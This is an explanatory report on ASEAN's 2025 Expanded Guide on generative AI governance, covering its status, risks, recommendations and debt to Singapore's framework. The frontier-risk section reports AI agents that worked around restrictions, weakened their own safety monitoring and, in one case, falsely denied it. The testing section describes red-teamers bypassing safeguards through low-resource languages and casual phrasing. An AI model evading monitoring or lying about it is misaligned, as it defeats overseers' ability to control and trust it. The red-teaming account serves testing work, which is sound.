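# ASEAN's 2025 guide to governing generative AI

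## What is the guide, who wrote it, and does it bind anyone?

The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (the Expanded Guide) is a 52-page policy document from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional organisation of eleven states. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code after learning from a large body of examples. ASEAN's digital ministers released the Expanded Guide in Bangkok in January 2025 to supplement a February 2024 guide (the 2024 Guide), which dealt mainly with older kinds of AI. The Expanded Guide covers six present risks, includes a page on longer-term dangers, and gives recommendations under nine headings. No government or company is required to follow it.

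### ASEAN and its digital ministers

ASEAN's eleven members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Timor-Leste joined only on 26 October 2025, according to ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025), so the "ASEAN Member States" who share credit for the Expanded Guide are the other ten.

Under Article 20 of the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*, ASEAN's members decide by "consultation and consensus", and Article 2 commits them to stay out of one another's internal affairs. If consensus fails, the summit of heads of government may choose another way to decide. A serious breach of the Charter also goes to the summit, where the accused government has a seat. *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus*, published on the commentary site Fulcrum, points out that it is unclear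 whether the summit then needs consensus too. The Charter contains no fines and no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. Leaders signed an amendment in May 2026, the *2026 Cebu Protocol to Amend the Charter*, but it only updates the membership list, flag and emblem to include Timor-Leste.

The digital ministers meet once a year as the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), with a group of senior officials, ADGSOM, under them. The January 2026 reprint of ASEAN's Charter lists ADGMIN among the ministerial bodies of the ASEAN Economic Community. Article 10 has these bodies carry out summit decisions in their field, strengthen cooperation, and send reports and recommendations to the bodies above them, but gives them no power to make law. Members can still bind themselves by agreement, and ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2025) from the Bangkok meeting shows that they were then negotiating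 one on the digital economy, but for generative AI the ministers issued only guidance.

### Generative AI, developers and deployers

The Expanded ASEAN Guide contrasts generative AI with "traditional" AI, such as a spam filter, which people train to classify data or make recommendations. A generative system picks up statistical patterns from its training data and uses them to produce new material that resembles that data, usually in answer to a written instruction called a prompt. It is built on a foundation model, a large statistical model trained on content in order to generate content. The guide uses the term "Gen AI system" only for the whole product, which includes one or more foundation models, the infrastructure, the user interface, the added safety measures and the application built on top. It also states that such systems "are not creative, self-aware, or intelligent". All three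 claims are disputed, but none of the guide's recommendations depends on them.

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) defines three roles, and its definitions still apply. A developer is an entity that "designs, codes, or produces an AI system". A deployer uses or implements one, whether its own staff or an outside firm built it. A user is anyone who interacts with the system and can be affected by its decisions. If a hospital buys a chatbot for its patients, the hospital is a deployer and the company that made the chatbot is a developer. That company may have licensed the underlying model from a third firm. Such chains are common with generative AI, so the Expanded Guide often discusses who is responsible for a failure.

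### From the 2024 Guide to Bangkok

The 2024 Guide grew out of ASEAN's five-year digital plan, the Digital Masterplan 2025, which called for a regional policy on best practice in AI governance. Singapore led the work through its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the country's telecoms and media. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*.

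It is a practical handbook for organisations that build or use traditional AI commercially, and it includes a risk questionnaire adapted from one by Singapore's data protection regulator. Under its seven principles, AI systems should be transparent and explainable, treat people fairly, be safe and secure, serve human interests, protect privacy and handle data properly, work robustly and reliably, and have people who are accountable for them.

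The Expanded ASEAN Guide keeps all seven principles and adds notes on what generative AI changes, including where it makes the principles much harder to apply. On explainability, the guide says that satisfying explanations are difficult because the neural networks are so complex. It suggests better traceability (keeping a record of how a system was built and how it reached its outputs) as a fallback, but adds that this "may also have its limits". On robustness, it accepts that a generative system will not give the same answer every time, so it advises developers and deployers to set measurable standards for an acceptable range of outcomes. On accountability, it says that control can shift between developers, deployers and users, and that responsibility has to shift with it. On transparency, it says developers should tell users and deployers what they need to know, but may weigh this against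 their own trade secrets, a qualification that recurs through the document.

The 2024 ASEAN Guide, the first of the two, had already proposed an adaptation for generative AI in its regional recommendations, along with a working group with representatives from every member state and a collection of case studies. It listed the six risks that the adaptation should address and suggested some remedies, including a framework for sharing responsibility between the parties and digital watermarks to mark AI-made content. It described guidelines for generative AI as "a good initial project" for the new group.

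ASEAN set up the group within weeks, at a March 2024 retreat of senior digital officials and telecoms regulators in Phnom Penh, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. IMDA chairs the group. In January 2025 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, listed the expanded guide among the group's projects and called ASEAN one of the few multinational groupings to have attempted this, in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers* (2025).

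At the Bangkok meeting on 16 and 17 January 2025, the ministers also widened the working group's responsibilities beyond AI governance. Under ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), the group was to support the senior officials in leading all of ASEAN's AI initiatives, particularly on policy, safety, laws, regulations and standards. The ministers also encouraged ASEAN's other sectoral bodies to consult those officials before starting AI projects. According to IMDA, the group's remit now ranges from drafting regional standards to joint research and training workshops, and its listed partners include the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft, Google and UNESCO.

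Sources differ on what the ministers did with the guide. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records in *ASEAN* (2025) that they "adopted" it and classifies it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement". The Thai newspaper The Nation reported in *Digital future of ASEAN takes shape at Bangkok meeting* (2025) that they approved it. The law firm Baker McKenzie used "launched" in *Singapore* (2025), and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission used "unveiled" in *Three Guides Unveiled at ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) 2025* (2025).

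In their ASEAN joint statement, the ministers "welcomed" the guide, a milder word than most of these. They did formally adopt the Bangkok Digital Declaration on 17 January, but it does not say they endorsed or even welcomed the guide. It only refers to cooperation on generative AI "as outlined in" the guide.

The ministers only welcomed the 2025 guide, though at the same meeting they endorsed a digital work plan with China and a technical framework for digital government. The difference probably doesn't mean much, since they also welcomed, but did not endorse, a guide on anonymising data and a set of recommendations against online scams. Welcoming seems to have been the usual treatment for finished guidance, and endorsement would not have created a legal duty either. Still, the 2024 Guide describes itself as "an ASEAN-endorsed framework", and the 2025 guide does not. Calling the 2025 guide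 an "agreement" would certainly be too strong.

### How the guide came together

The Expanded Guide names no individual authors and credits all the member states together. The working group led the drafting, and Singapore was unusually well placed to influence it. Singapore's IMDA had led the 2024 Guide and chaired the working group, and Singapore also chaired ADGMIN through 2024, when the group did its work. The Expanded Guide's nine headings match those of a framework Singapore had published for itself in May 2024.

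The Expanded ASEAN Guide lists three inputs in its methodology appendix: a literature review, consultations among the member states, and advice from experts at the consulting firm Accenture. The review covered documents from governments (the EU's AI Act, American and British policy papers, Chinese declarations and a Chinese safety framework), international bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the UN, and technology companies. The published list includes one document each from Google, Meta and Microsoft, with Google's titled *An AI Opportunity Agenda for ASEAN*. Of the 32 titles, five come from Singapore and none from any other ASEAN country. The guide calls the list "not exhaustive", so the drafters may have read more from the region.

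The appendix does not mention a public consultation or any outside experts other than Accenture's. By contrast, IMDA reports that consultations for the 2024 Guide included the member states, ASEAN's foreign partners and "key industry partners".

Accenture appears in the guide in two further places. The drafters offer four use cases as examples of good practice, and one is Accenture's Responsible AI Internal Programme, which assesses, tests and monitors the AI that the firm uses or builds for clients. The other three are a Vietnamese language model, a Thai language model and a Singaporean testing toolkit. According to the guide, member states submitted all four.

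Accenture is also the source of the guide's headline economic figure. Early in the introduction, the drafters describe generative AI as an enormous opportunity for ASEAN's members and put its total value across "the greater APAC region" (Asia-Pacific) at nearly S$6 trillion through 2038. They don't name the source in the sentence itself, but the endnote leads to Accenture's *Gen AI-powered reinvention*, a report aimed at business leaders. The figure there is US$4.5 trillion, or about S$6 trillion at the exchange rates of the time.

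Accenture said the region could gain this sum if firms adopt the technology responsibly, at scale and with a "people-centric approach", a condition the guide leaves out. In a press release that the New Zealand site Scoop carried as *Responsible Gen AI Adoption Could Add An Extra Of 4.5 Trillion*, the firm put the gain at about half as much if companies adopt aggressively without investing in people and work processes. According to the release, Accenture modelled four economies, Australia, China, India and Japan, none of which belongs to ASEAN. The company also surveyed executives in Singapore, but neither document contains an estimate for Southeast Asia.

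### Whom it addresses, and what it asks of them

The Expanded ASEAN Guide ends with two sentences on its legal status. Member states are "recommended" to put its proposals into practice, but only "on a voluntary basis", so a government that ignores them doesn't have to explain why. A company also breaks no rule by ignoring the guide. Nothing in it replaces or changes anyone's obligations or rights under any member state's laws. If a company trains a model on personal data in a country with a data protection act, that act still governs what it may do, as it did before January 2025.

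The closing words of the 2024 Guide are nearly identical, except that they address the voluntary recommendation to "member states, developers and deployers". The 2025 closing omits developers and deployers, which fits a document that its drafters describe as a resource for ASEAN policymakers. However, the pages on the seven principles still give companies a lot of advice about testing for bias, guarding against attacks and disclosing where their data came from.

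A bigger difficulty is that the guide asks member states to apply recommendations that were not written for them. Twenty pages before that request, the chapter of recommendations opens with a note that it is for policymakers "at the ASEAN level", and that recommendations to national policymakers "are not included in this exercise". It is hard to see how a single member state could apply them. A government might run its own campaign to teach people about generative AI, which is one of the suggestions, but it can't agree on a list of testing tools for the whole region or align ten countries' data protection standards by itself.

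The drafters may have carried the closing clause over from the 2024 ASEAN Guide, where it made more sense because that guide has a full chapter of national recommendations on training workers, supporting start-ups, funding research, promoting governance tools and raising public awareness. A more charitable reading is that ASEAN can do only what its members agree to, so a state "applies" the Expanded Guide by backing joint projects in the working group. Official descriptions of the document tend to support this second reading. PDPC calls it a range of "suggested policy actions that ASEAN can consider", and its drafters place it within "ASEAN's internal discourse on next steps".

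On that reading, the Expanded Guide is closer to a work programme for a committee than to a code of conduct. It describes the risks of generative AI and explains the principles, but it gives no advice to officials deciding what to put into their own country's rules. For that they have to go back to the 2024 Guide, whose national recommendations still stand but were written for traditional AI. When the 2024 Guide came out, the US-ASEAN Business Council judged that its effect would depend on how closely governments referred to it in their national strategies, and the Expanded Guide gives governments much less material to refer to.

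## What does it say about deepfakes, disinformation, copyright and other risks?

The Expanded ASEAN Guide describes six present risks of generative AI on a single page, with a sentence or two for each. The list comes from the 2024 ASEAN Guide, which explains how the harms come about in more detail, giving each risk at least a paragraph and usually an example. The Expanded Guide adds that norms and practices in industry and society are already addressing many of the risks "effectively", but it cites no evidence.

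### Mistakes and anthropomorphism

A language model writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. This process doesn't check whether the result is true, so a model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. People in the field call such errors hallucinations. Both guides give the same two examples: bad medical advice and code with security holes.

The Expanded Guide puts anthropomorphism in the title of its first risk but describes only hallucinations, which are a different problem. Anthropomorphism normally means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human, as when a lonely user comes to believe that a chatbot cares about them. That can happen even if the chatbot never gets a fact wrong. The confusion seems to come from the 2024 ASEAN Guide, which treats the two as the same when it states that human-like mistakes "take on anthropomorphisation,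 commonly known as 'hallucinations'".

Neither guide explains anthropomorphism anywhere else. The Expanded ASEAN Guide comes close. Its introduction says that these systems can imitate human behaviour without being self-aware, and its transparency principle says that users should know they are dealing with AI. That helps, but people can grow attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. The guide has no advice on emotional dependence or on products designed to seem like friends.

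### Disinformation, deepfakes and fraud

The title of the second risk, "factually inaccurate responses and disinformation", is also broader than the text beneath it. The first risk already covers inaccurate responses, which are mistakes. Disinformation is false information spread on purpose, and the 2024 ASEAN Guide deals mostly with people who use generative AI to make fake news convincing in text, images and video. The 2025 version shortens this to a line about AI systems that "amplify false or misleading information" and doesn't mention the people responsible. That omission affects the choice of remedy, because a more accurate model will make fewer accidental errors but won't stop someone from using it to create a false story.

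Noel Hidalgo Tan, an official at the ASEAN Secretariat, later said that AI does not create misinformation but makes it quicker and easier to produce and spread, according to People's Army Newspaper's *ASEAN media urged to uphold trust, embrace AI responsibly*. Tan was speaking about a ten-year work plan for information and media, in which ASEAN (2026) lists AI and "information maladies" among four shifts redefining the region's media.

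The third risk is deepfakes and fraud. A deepfake is realistic but artificial media, often showing a real person saying or doing something they never did. The 2024 ASEAN Guide defines deepfakes as videos or images, and the 2025 guide adds audio, which matters for phone scams. The 2024 guide also points out that bad spelling and grammar used to give away many phishing emails, which are fraudulent emails sent to obtain passwords or money, and that generative AI removes this warning sign.

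The Expanded ASEAN Guide notes that deepfakes have legitimate uses in marketing, education and historical reconstruction. It also mentions non-consensual deepfake pornography and more sophisticated scams, but only on its page about long-term "frontier" risks. That is an odd place for them, since both were already common when the guide came out.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

The guide's main answer to deepfakes and disinformation is content provenance, which is information about a piece of media's origin and editing history. Two techniques can supply this information.

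A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. When an AI system generates an image, an algorithm makes small changes that people can't see, and a matching algorithm can later scan the image and find them. Audio watermarks do the same with changes that people can't hear. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, published by the AI Verify Foundation in May 2024, gives Google DeepMind's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature as its examples. At that time there was no common standard, so only the company that had inserted a watermark could read it. Someone checking a suspicious picture might have had to try one company's detector after another.

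Signed metadata is a record that travels with the file. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a consortium whose backers include Adobe and Microsoft. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records how it made or changed the file, adds a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Other software can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the content without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

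Both techniques can fail. The Expanded ASEAN Guide acknowledges that people may be able to modify some watermarks and remove some metadata. The AI Verify Foundation framework adds that some online platforms strip the metadata when a user uploads a file, many creation and display tools may not support the technology in the near term, and few consumers understand it. It also says malicious actors could use the technology to create "a false sense of authenticity". A valid signature shows which device or program signed the record, but not that the scene was real. Someone could display a deepfake on a good screen, photograph it with a C2PA camera and get a properly signed photograph. A missing label is also little evidence that media is fake, since most genuine media has no label.

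Because of these weaknesses, the Expanded ASEAN Guide concludes that policies and enforcement must support the technology, but it doesn't propose any. Its one recommendation under this heading is for ASEAN to use its "convening power" to get governments, companies, civil society and academics to share good practice. ASEAN would also help members learn how their own policies and enforcement could support the technology, build a regional repository of real examples of provenance techniques, and follow global norms and adopt widely recognised solutions where possible. A separate recommendation on public education calls for teaching people, especially in "lower-opportunity communities", to spot AI-made content and use provenance labels.

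None of this involves asking AI companies to label their output or platforms to preserve the labels. The guide mentions that Google and Meta are introducing AI labels on YouTube and Instagram, but it doesn't suggest that others do the same. The AI Verify Foundation framework is more specific. It proposes working with publishers, which seems to include social media platforms and browsers, so that people can see provenance details where they view the content. It also suggests standard labels for different kinds of edit, to distinguish a photograph with a small AI-made patch from a wholly generated one. The ASEAN guide leaves out both ideas.

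### A scam call in a cloned voice

A scammer could find an online video of a woman in Manila, copy her voice with AI, and call her mother to say she has had an accident and needs money at once.

If a scammer uses a commercial service to clone someone's voice, the developer could demand proof that the speaker has consented. The safety guidelines for developers that the Expanded ASEAN Guide proposes could include such a check. But the guidelines would be voluntary, and the scammer could avoid the check by running an openly available model on a private computer. A responsible service would also hide a watermark in the cloned speech, but the scammer could avoid that by using a service that doesn't add one.

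The provenance proposals do almost nothing during the call. Signed metadata is attached to a file, but the mother hears only a stream of sound. A watermark might survive the compression on the line, but her phone would need software that can detect the AI company's particular watermark. The guide doesn't ask phone makers or telecoms firms to provide that software.

A public education campaign could warn the mother before the scammer calls. The guide suggests teaching people to spot AI-made content and use provenance labels, but neither helps much against a good imitation on a poor line. Teaching people to hang up and call the relative back on their usual number would be better, because it works whether or not the voice is real. The guide doesn't include that advice, though a regional campaign easily could.

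If the mother pays, the guide's proposal for a common understanding of AI incidents might help officials count the case. If she recorded the call, an investigator could also check the recording for a watermark. But nothing in the guide would stop the payment or get the money back, since that depends on banks, police and phone companies. ASEAN's recommendations on online scams are in a separate document.

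### Copyright

Developers train generative AI on huge collections of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright. In one sentence, the Expanded ASEAN Guide warns of "legal repercussions" if developers train on copyrighted works without "an appropriate legal basis" or if a system's output is too close to an existing work.

In the 2024 ASEAN Guide, the legal basis for using copyrighted work is either the owner's permission or a fair-use exception in local law. The same paragraph suggests that output might infringe copyright if it closely resembles the "style and/or form" of a work. The later version drops that phrase, probably rightly, because copyright generally protects a particular work and not a style. Both versions treat copyright mainly as a legal risk for whoever builds or uses the system, and neither mentions the illustrators or reporters who may lose income.

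The Expanded ASEAN Guide leaves copyright out of its recommendations. None of its 14 "areas for ASEAN to explore" deals with it. The introduction to the data recommendations mentions "usage rights" as something to manage, but the recommendations themselves concern data sharing, personal data and data quality. A recommendation about what developers should disclose to deployers does mention intellectual property, but it means the developers' own, which they are entitled to protect.

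One of the guide's examples of good practice is PhoGPT, a language model that the Vietnamese company VinAI trained on 102 billion words from sources including books and news articles. The guide praises the model for making AI more accessible in Vietnamese, but doesn't mention whether the authors and publishers agreed or were paid. Another example is SEA-LION, a family of models from the national programme AI Singapore, which used material from the internet as well as text that media partners contributed directly. The guide could have discussed whether such partnerships might work across the region.

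In Singapore's framework, the AI Verify Foundation describes both sides of this dispute. Copyright owners want payment for the use of their works in training because they fear that the resulting systems will compete with them. They favour licensing, and where the law already lets developers copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), they want a right to opt out. Others reply that training doesn't infringe copyright because it doesn't use the creative expression in a work. Getting consent from every owner would also be hard, and models might perform worse with less data.

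The framework recommends that policymakers "foster open dialogue" among everyone concerned and look for balanced solutions, but it doesn't settle the argument. ASEAN could easily have adopted this advice, since the Expanded Guide recommends dialogue on most other subjects.

The guide doesn't explain the omission. One likely reason is that ASEAN works by consensus and its members' laws differ widely. Singapore has an exception that allows text and data mining for AI training, while Thailand has nothing comparable, according to Managing IP's *Copyright challenges in AI model training under Thailand’s legal framework*. Other countries don't offer an obvious model either. Singapore's Ministry of Law observed in its *Public Consultation on AI and IP* (2026) that countries differ more on AI training than on the other questions it was considering.

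The digital ministers may also have seen copyright as a matter for ASEAN's intellectual property officials, who have their own working group and a new action plan for 2026 to 2030. ASEAN (2025) summarises the plan under five headings, such as stronger national systems and better enforcement, none of which mentions AI. However, VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reports 2025 strides at ASEAN working group's meeting on IP* describes a session in Bali where Vietnam briefed the other members on its rules for using copyrighted material in AI training, though this was not a proposal for the region.

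Journalists have pushed harder. *Asian newsrooms warn Big Tech is choking press freedom* (Angelo) reported that thirteen independent newsrooms in Southeast Asia issued a manifesto for World Press Freedom Day attacking "parasitic" AI scrapers, programs that copy articles in bulk. In October 2026, a forum in Bali then produced a joint declaration on journalism and copyright. *Deklarasi Bali* (Ariesta, 2026) lists its four commitments: recognising the economic value of journalism, strengthening copyright law, promoting fair and transparent trade in news, and expanding regional cooperation and collective bargaining.

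The declaration was a joint statement by the participants in a forum, according to Aryodamar (2026) in *Forum Jurnalis ASEAN Sampaikan 4 Sikap, Sorot Perlindungan Karya*. It was not a decision by ASEAN's ministers or leaders, and it doesn't bind any government. Indonesia's Law Ministry and Press Council organised the event for media professionals, policymakers, academics and lawyers from the region and from Scotland, according to Antara News' *Indonesia hosts ASEAN forum on journalistic copyright protection* (2026). The headlines make the declaration sound more official than it was. Ariesta opens by saying that the countries of Southeast Asia agreed to it, and Thailand Business News' *ASEAN Statement Calls on Nations to Safeguard Journalism Against Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits "ASEAN countries" in its page description. The top of that article credits "ASEAN media leaders", which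 is more accurate.

At the forum, Press Council chair Komaruddin Hidayat asked whether journalists should receive a share of the value that AI systems create from their work, according to Antara News' *Press Council urges ASEAN journalist solidarity in digital age* (2026). The Expanded Guide does not address this question.

### Privacy and embedded bias

Privacy gets more attention. In learning to predict its training text, a model can store some passages word for word, particularly if they appeared many times. It may then repeat a stranger's personal details, by accident or because someone has written prompts to extract them. The 2024 ASEAN Guide describes this as a "tendency" of generative systems and gives medical records as an example. The 2025 version says more mildly that systems "occasionally" memorise data. Both also warn about employees who paste confidential information into a chatbot.

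The Expanded ASEAN Guide recommends that organisations collect no more data than necessary, build systems that refuse to reveal personal data, and make sure there is a legal basis for using it. It also recommends anonymising data, but only where this doesn't "unjustifiably jeopardise model effectiveness", and it doesn't say who decides what is justified. The guide notes that people have questioned whether developers have any proper legal basis for scraping personal data from the web, but it doesn't answer the question.

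The last of the six risks is bias. The 2024 ASEAN Guide takes its example from a 2023 Singapore discussion paper. Image generators prompted with "African worker" may show someone in tattered clothes with crude tools, while "European worker" yields wealthy-looking people. Such stereotypes come from the training data, and products built on the same foundation model can inherit them.

The Expanded ASEAN Guide adds that biased human feedback and users' prompts can also skew the results, and that data from the internet over-represents well-connected people who use common languages. This is a concern in a region where many people speak Khmer, Lao or Javanese. Yet the two tests it describes, BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts, use only English prompts. BOLD has 23,679 prompts on subjects such as gender, race and religion, and scores the sentiment of a model's replies. A model could do well on both tests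 and still produce stereotypes in Khmer. The regional benchmarks that the guide proposes would help fill this gap if ASEAN creates them.

### Frontier and systemic risks

The guide describes some risks as long-term and "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". People might misuse generative AI to get dangerous information, including information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to help them carry out cyber-attacks. Other risks include loss of control and misalignment, in which systems that work and improve themselves without human oversight pursue goals that harm people.

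The Expanded ASEAN Guide also lists "systemic" risks, which come from widespread use of AI rather than from any one system. These include disruption to jobs and growing demand for electricity and water. None of the 14 recommendations deals with energy use. For frontier risks, the guide mostly proposes sharing safety research among members and considering AI-written phishing emails and code in future security guidelines.

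The guide says that experts disagree about whether and when AI could become "fully autonomous and independent of human constraint", but that there is "broad consensus" that current technology can't pose such risks. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 don't refute this if it means only complete escape from human control. But they show that partial failures of control already happen, so the guide's page on the subject was badly out of date by late 2026. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it, according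 to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

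## What does it recommend, and how much of that comes from Singapore?

The Expanded Guide makes 14 recommendations under nine headings, which it calls dimensions. The headings are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance, safety research, and AI for public good. Singapore's framework has the same nine headings in the same order.

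That framework came from the AI Verify Foundation, a group of companies and other organisations that IMDA set up in 2023 to work on AI testing. The foundation and IMDA released a draft for international comment on 16 January 2024 and the final version on 30 May. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, the safety group Apollo Research and the US Department of Commerce sent feedback. Like the ASEAN guide, the framework is voluntary.

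The Expanded ASEAN Guide takes much more than headings from Singapore's framework, which it names only once, in the reading list of its methodology appendix. Both documents use cloud computing as the model for sharing responsibility, compare disclosure to food labels, and cite finance and healthcare to justify outside testing. Both call incident reporting "an established practice". The overlap is unsurprising, since a Singapore agency chaired the drafting group. A clearer credit would still have helped, because Singapore's text is more useful on several subjects.

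### Accountability

A cloud company is usually responsible for securing the underlying infrastructure, while each customer secures the applications it runs there. The AI Verify Foundation framework would extend this arrangement to generative AI and give each party duties that match its degree of control. For example, some developers publish a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for anyone to download. A deployer that uses such a model has more control over it, so it should also download it from a reputable platform to reduce the risk of getting a copy that someone has tampered with.

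ASEAN adopts the cloud comparison and proposes forums where developers, deployers, regulators, cloud companies and civil society can work out a common understanding. The result might be a voluntary framework or a set of principles.

Singapore's framework also considers what happens after someone gets hurt. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose. A division of duties might show whether the hospital or the developer should have caught the error, but it wouldn't pay the patient. The AI Verify Foundation framework discusses three things that could help:

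- Developers could accept some of the liability themselves, as several already do when a customer faces a copyright claim over an AI product.
- Governments could update their laws so that victims can prove more easily that an AI product caused the damage. The framework's examples are two EU directives, neither of them in force at the time.
- No-fault insurance could pay whoever was to blame, as it does for some car accidents in the United States.

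The Expanded Guide contains none of these. Singapore didn't commit to them either, and its framework says only that no-fault insurance "warrants further study". Still, a policymaker who reads only the Expanded Guide would not learn that compensation is part of the problem.

### Disclosure by developers

The third dimension, trusted development and deployment, covers safety practices inside companies. ASEAN first recommends writing regional guidelines that cover a model from development to release, in line with the work of international standards bodies. Its second recommendation is to "look at guidelines around common disclosure elements", meaning the facts that a developer should give the organisations using its model, but ASEAN doesn't list these elements.

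Singapore had already published a list. The AI Verify Foundation framework suggests that developers disclose seven things:

- the types of training data and how they processed it
- the computing infrastructure and, where possible, its environmental impact
- the main results of their evaluations
- the safety measures they took
- the known risks and limitations
- the intended use
- how they use and protect users' data

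The ASEAN guide keeps one item from the list, recommending in its pages on privacy that organisations be open about their types of training data "within reasonable commercial bounds". It omits the other six, although they would have fitted on half a page.

Singapore's framework goes further than the ASEAN guide on the most powerful models. It says developers of models with implications for national security or society should tell governments more, and that policymakers could set risk thresholds above which extra oversight applies. It also raises the possibility of required baseline safety tests. The ASEAN guide says riskier applications usually get more safeguards, but it proposes no threshold or required tests.

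The guide's example of good practice in this area is Accenture's internal programme. ASEAN says it began in 2022, has given basic training to about 750,000 staff and deeper ethics training to 30,000, and has evaluated thousands of client projects and internal applications. These figures measure effort, but the guide doesn't report how many risky projects the programme stopped or changed, which would better show whether other firms should copy it.

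### Testing in the region's own languages

The AI Verify Foundation framework calls for common benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for scoring a model, in the hope that international standards organisations will eventually adopt them. The Expanded Guide adds proposals for benchmarks that reflect Southeast Asia's languages, cultures and values, and for a list of preferred testing tools for the whole region. A company could then test a product once and show the same results in several countries.

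A test in Singapore later gave this idea strong support. In January 2026, more than 80 experts from China, India, Japan, Korea and every ASEAN country tried to make generative AI applications leak data, according to Teo's *Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Data Festival* (2026). Some teams found that an application refused a harmful request in English but answered it in Khmer. Others got past the safeguards with casual local phrasing after a formal version had failed. English benchmarks would miss both problems, and translating them carefully into formal Khmer would still miss the second.

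ASEAN's guidance is weaker on who should do the testing. Singapore's framework suggests that an accreditation scheme could eventually confirm that outside testers are competent and independent. The Expanded Guide says there must be enough independent testers, and that the list of tools should make the tools easier to compare, but it doesn't propose accreditation. Without accreditation, a company could hire a lenient tester and advertise the result.

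The guide's example here is Project Moonshot, a free, open-source toolkit that IMDA and its partners built in June 2024. It tests applications based on large language models by running benchmarks and scoring the answers. It also does automated red-teaming, in which software generates hostile prompts to see whether the application will produce something harmful. Moonshot puts the scores into a report for managers without a technical background. Some of its benchmarks come from the industry group MLCommons and the Beijing Academy of AI.

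### Data, the most regional part

The two data recommendations draw least on Singapore's work. One idea does appear in Singapore's AI Verify Foundation framework, which suggests that governments work with local communities to collect training data in languages that have little of it. But that suggestion was about each country collecting its own data, while ASEAN wants its members to share theirs, with a compendium of machine-readable sources from across the region. The guide argues that this would particularly help smaller firms, which can't afford to gather such data themselves.

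ASEAN's second data recommendation is a common approach to personal data and data governance. Data protection authorities would use an existing annual forum to bring their standards closer together, and ASEAN would develop regional benchmarks for data quality and advice on moving data across borders. The advice could be the hardest part, because the guide also promises to respect each member's rules on "data sovereignty", which can include limits on sending data abroad.

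ASEAN describes PhoGPT, which VinAI launched in 2023, as the first open-source large language model built for Vietnamese. It is small, with 3.7 billion parameters, and VinAI trained it in three months on relatively few processors. The company then used 70,000 example instructions and 290,000 conversations to make a chatbot version. According to the guide, PhoGPT beat many of the world's leading models on tests of accuracy about Vietnam when it came out, which suggests that good local data can make up for a small budget. However, the guide doesn't name the tests or the competing models, and the leading models of 2023 are now several generations old.

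ThaiLLM was still mostly a plan when the guide appeared. The Thai government was putting about US$3 million into it through the Big Data Institute, a public agency, with universities and research centres as partners. It was meant to be a shared national model that Thai start-ups could build on cheaply, with developers adding their own Thai text under open licences. The guide doesn't give the model's size or any test results.

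Singapore's SEA-LION comes closest to a regional model. The version ASEAN describes supported eleven languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil, and its makers were adding Javanese, Sundanese and two Philippine languages. They had tuned it for higher performance in only three: Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Those are among the region's bigger languages, so a shared collection of data would probably help the others most.

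### Incidents, security, research and public good

The table lists ASEAN's remaining recommendations beside their counterparts in Singapore's framework. It omits content provenance, which the ASEAN text also covers in less detail than Singapore's does.

| Dimension | Singapore's framework (2024) | Expanded Guide (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Channels for outsiders to report flaws, and a fixed time to repair them; a threshold for reporting severe incidents | A common understanding of what counts as an incident and how to track, document and report it |
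| Security | Security at every stage of design; filters for unsafe prompts; tools to find malicious code hidden in a model | Shared practice on rewards for finding flaws; regular exchange of information about attacks; guidelines on secure design and a library of threats |
| Safety and alignment research | More investment; a map of research directions; cooperation between national AI safety institutes | Forums to share research and choose regional priorities; dialogue between members' institutes |
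| AI for public good | Wider access and digital literacy; use by governments; retraining for workers; measurement of AI's carbon footprint | A multilingual compendium of good uses, especially by governments; public education and training for workers |

On incident reporting, the AI Verify Foundation framework gives two examples of deadlines, neither of them Singapore's own. Software companies typically get 90 days to fix a flaw reported by an outside researcher. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has 15 days to report a serious incident, such as one that leads to a death or badly disrupts critical infrastructure. The ASEAN guide recommends agreeing on definitions first and points to the OECD's work on them. That is a sensible first step, because countries can't compare incidents that they count differently. But the guide doesn't suggest a deadline or settle who should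 receive the reports.

The ASEAN guide makes three recommendations on security, more than on any other dimension, and covers the subject at least as fully as Singapore's framework does. One peculiar example, placed directly after the recommendation on finding security flaws, is a South Korean scheme for assessing the ethical impact of AI services, which has little to do with security. A better example is the guidance on securing AI systems that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published in October 2024. Computer Weekly reported that the agency released an addendum a year later.

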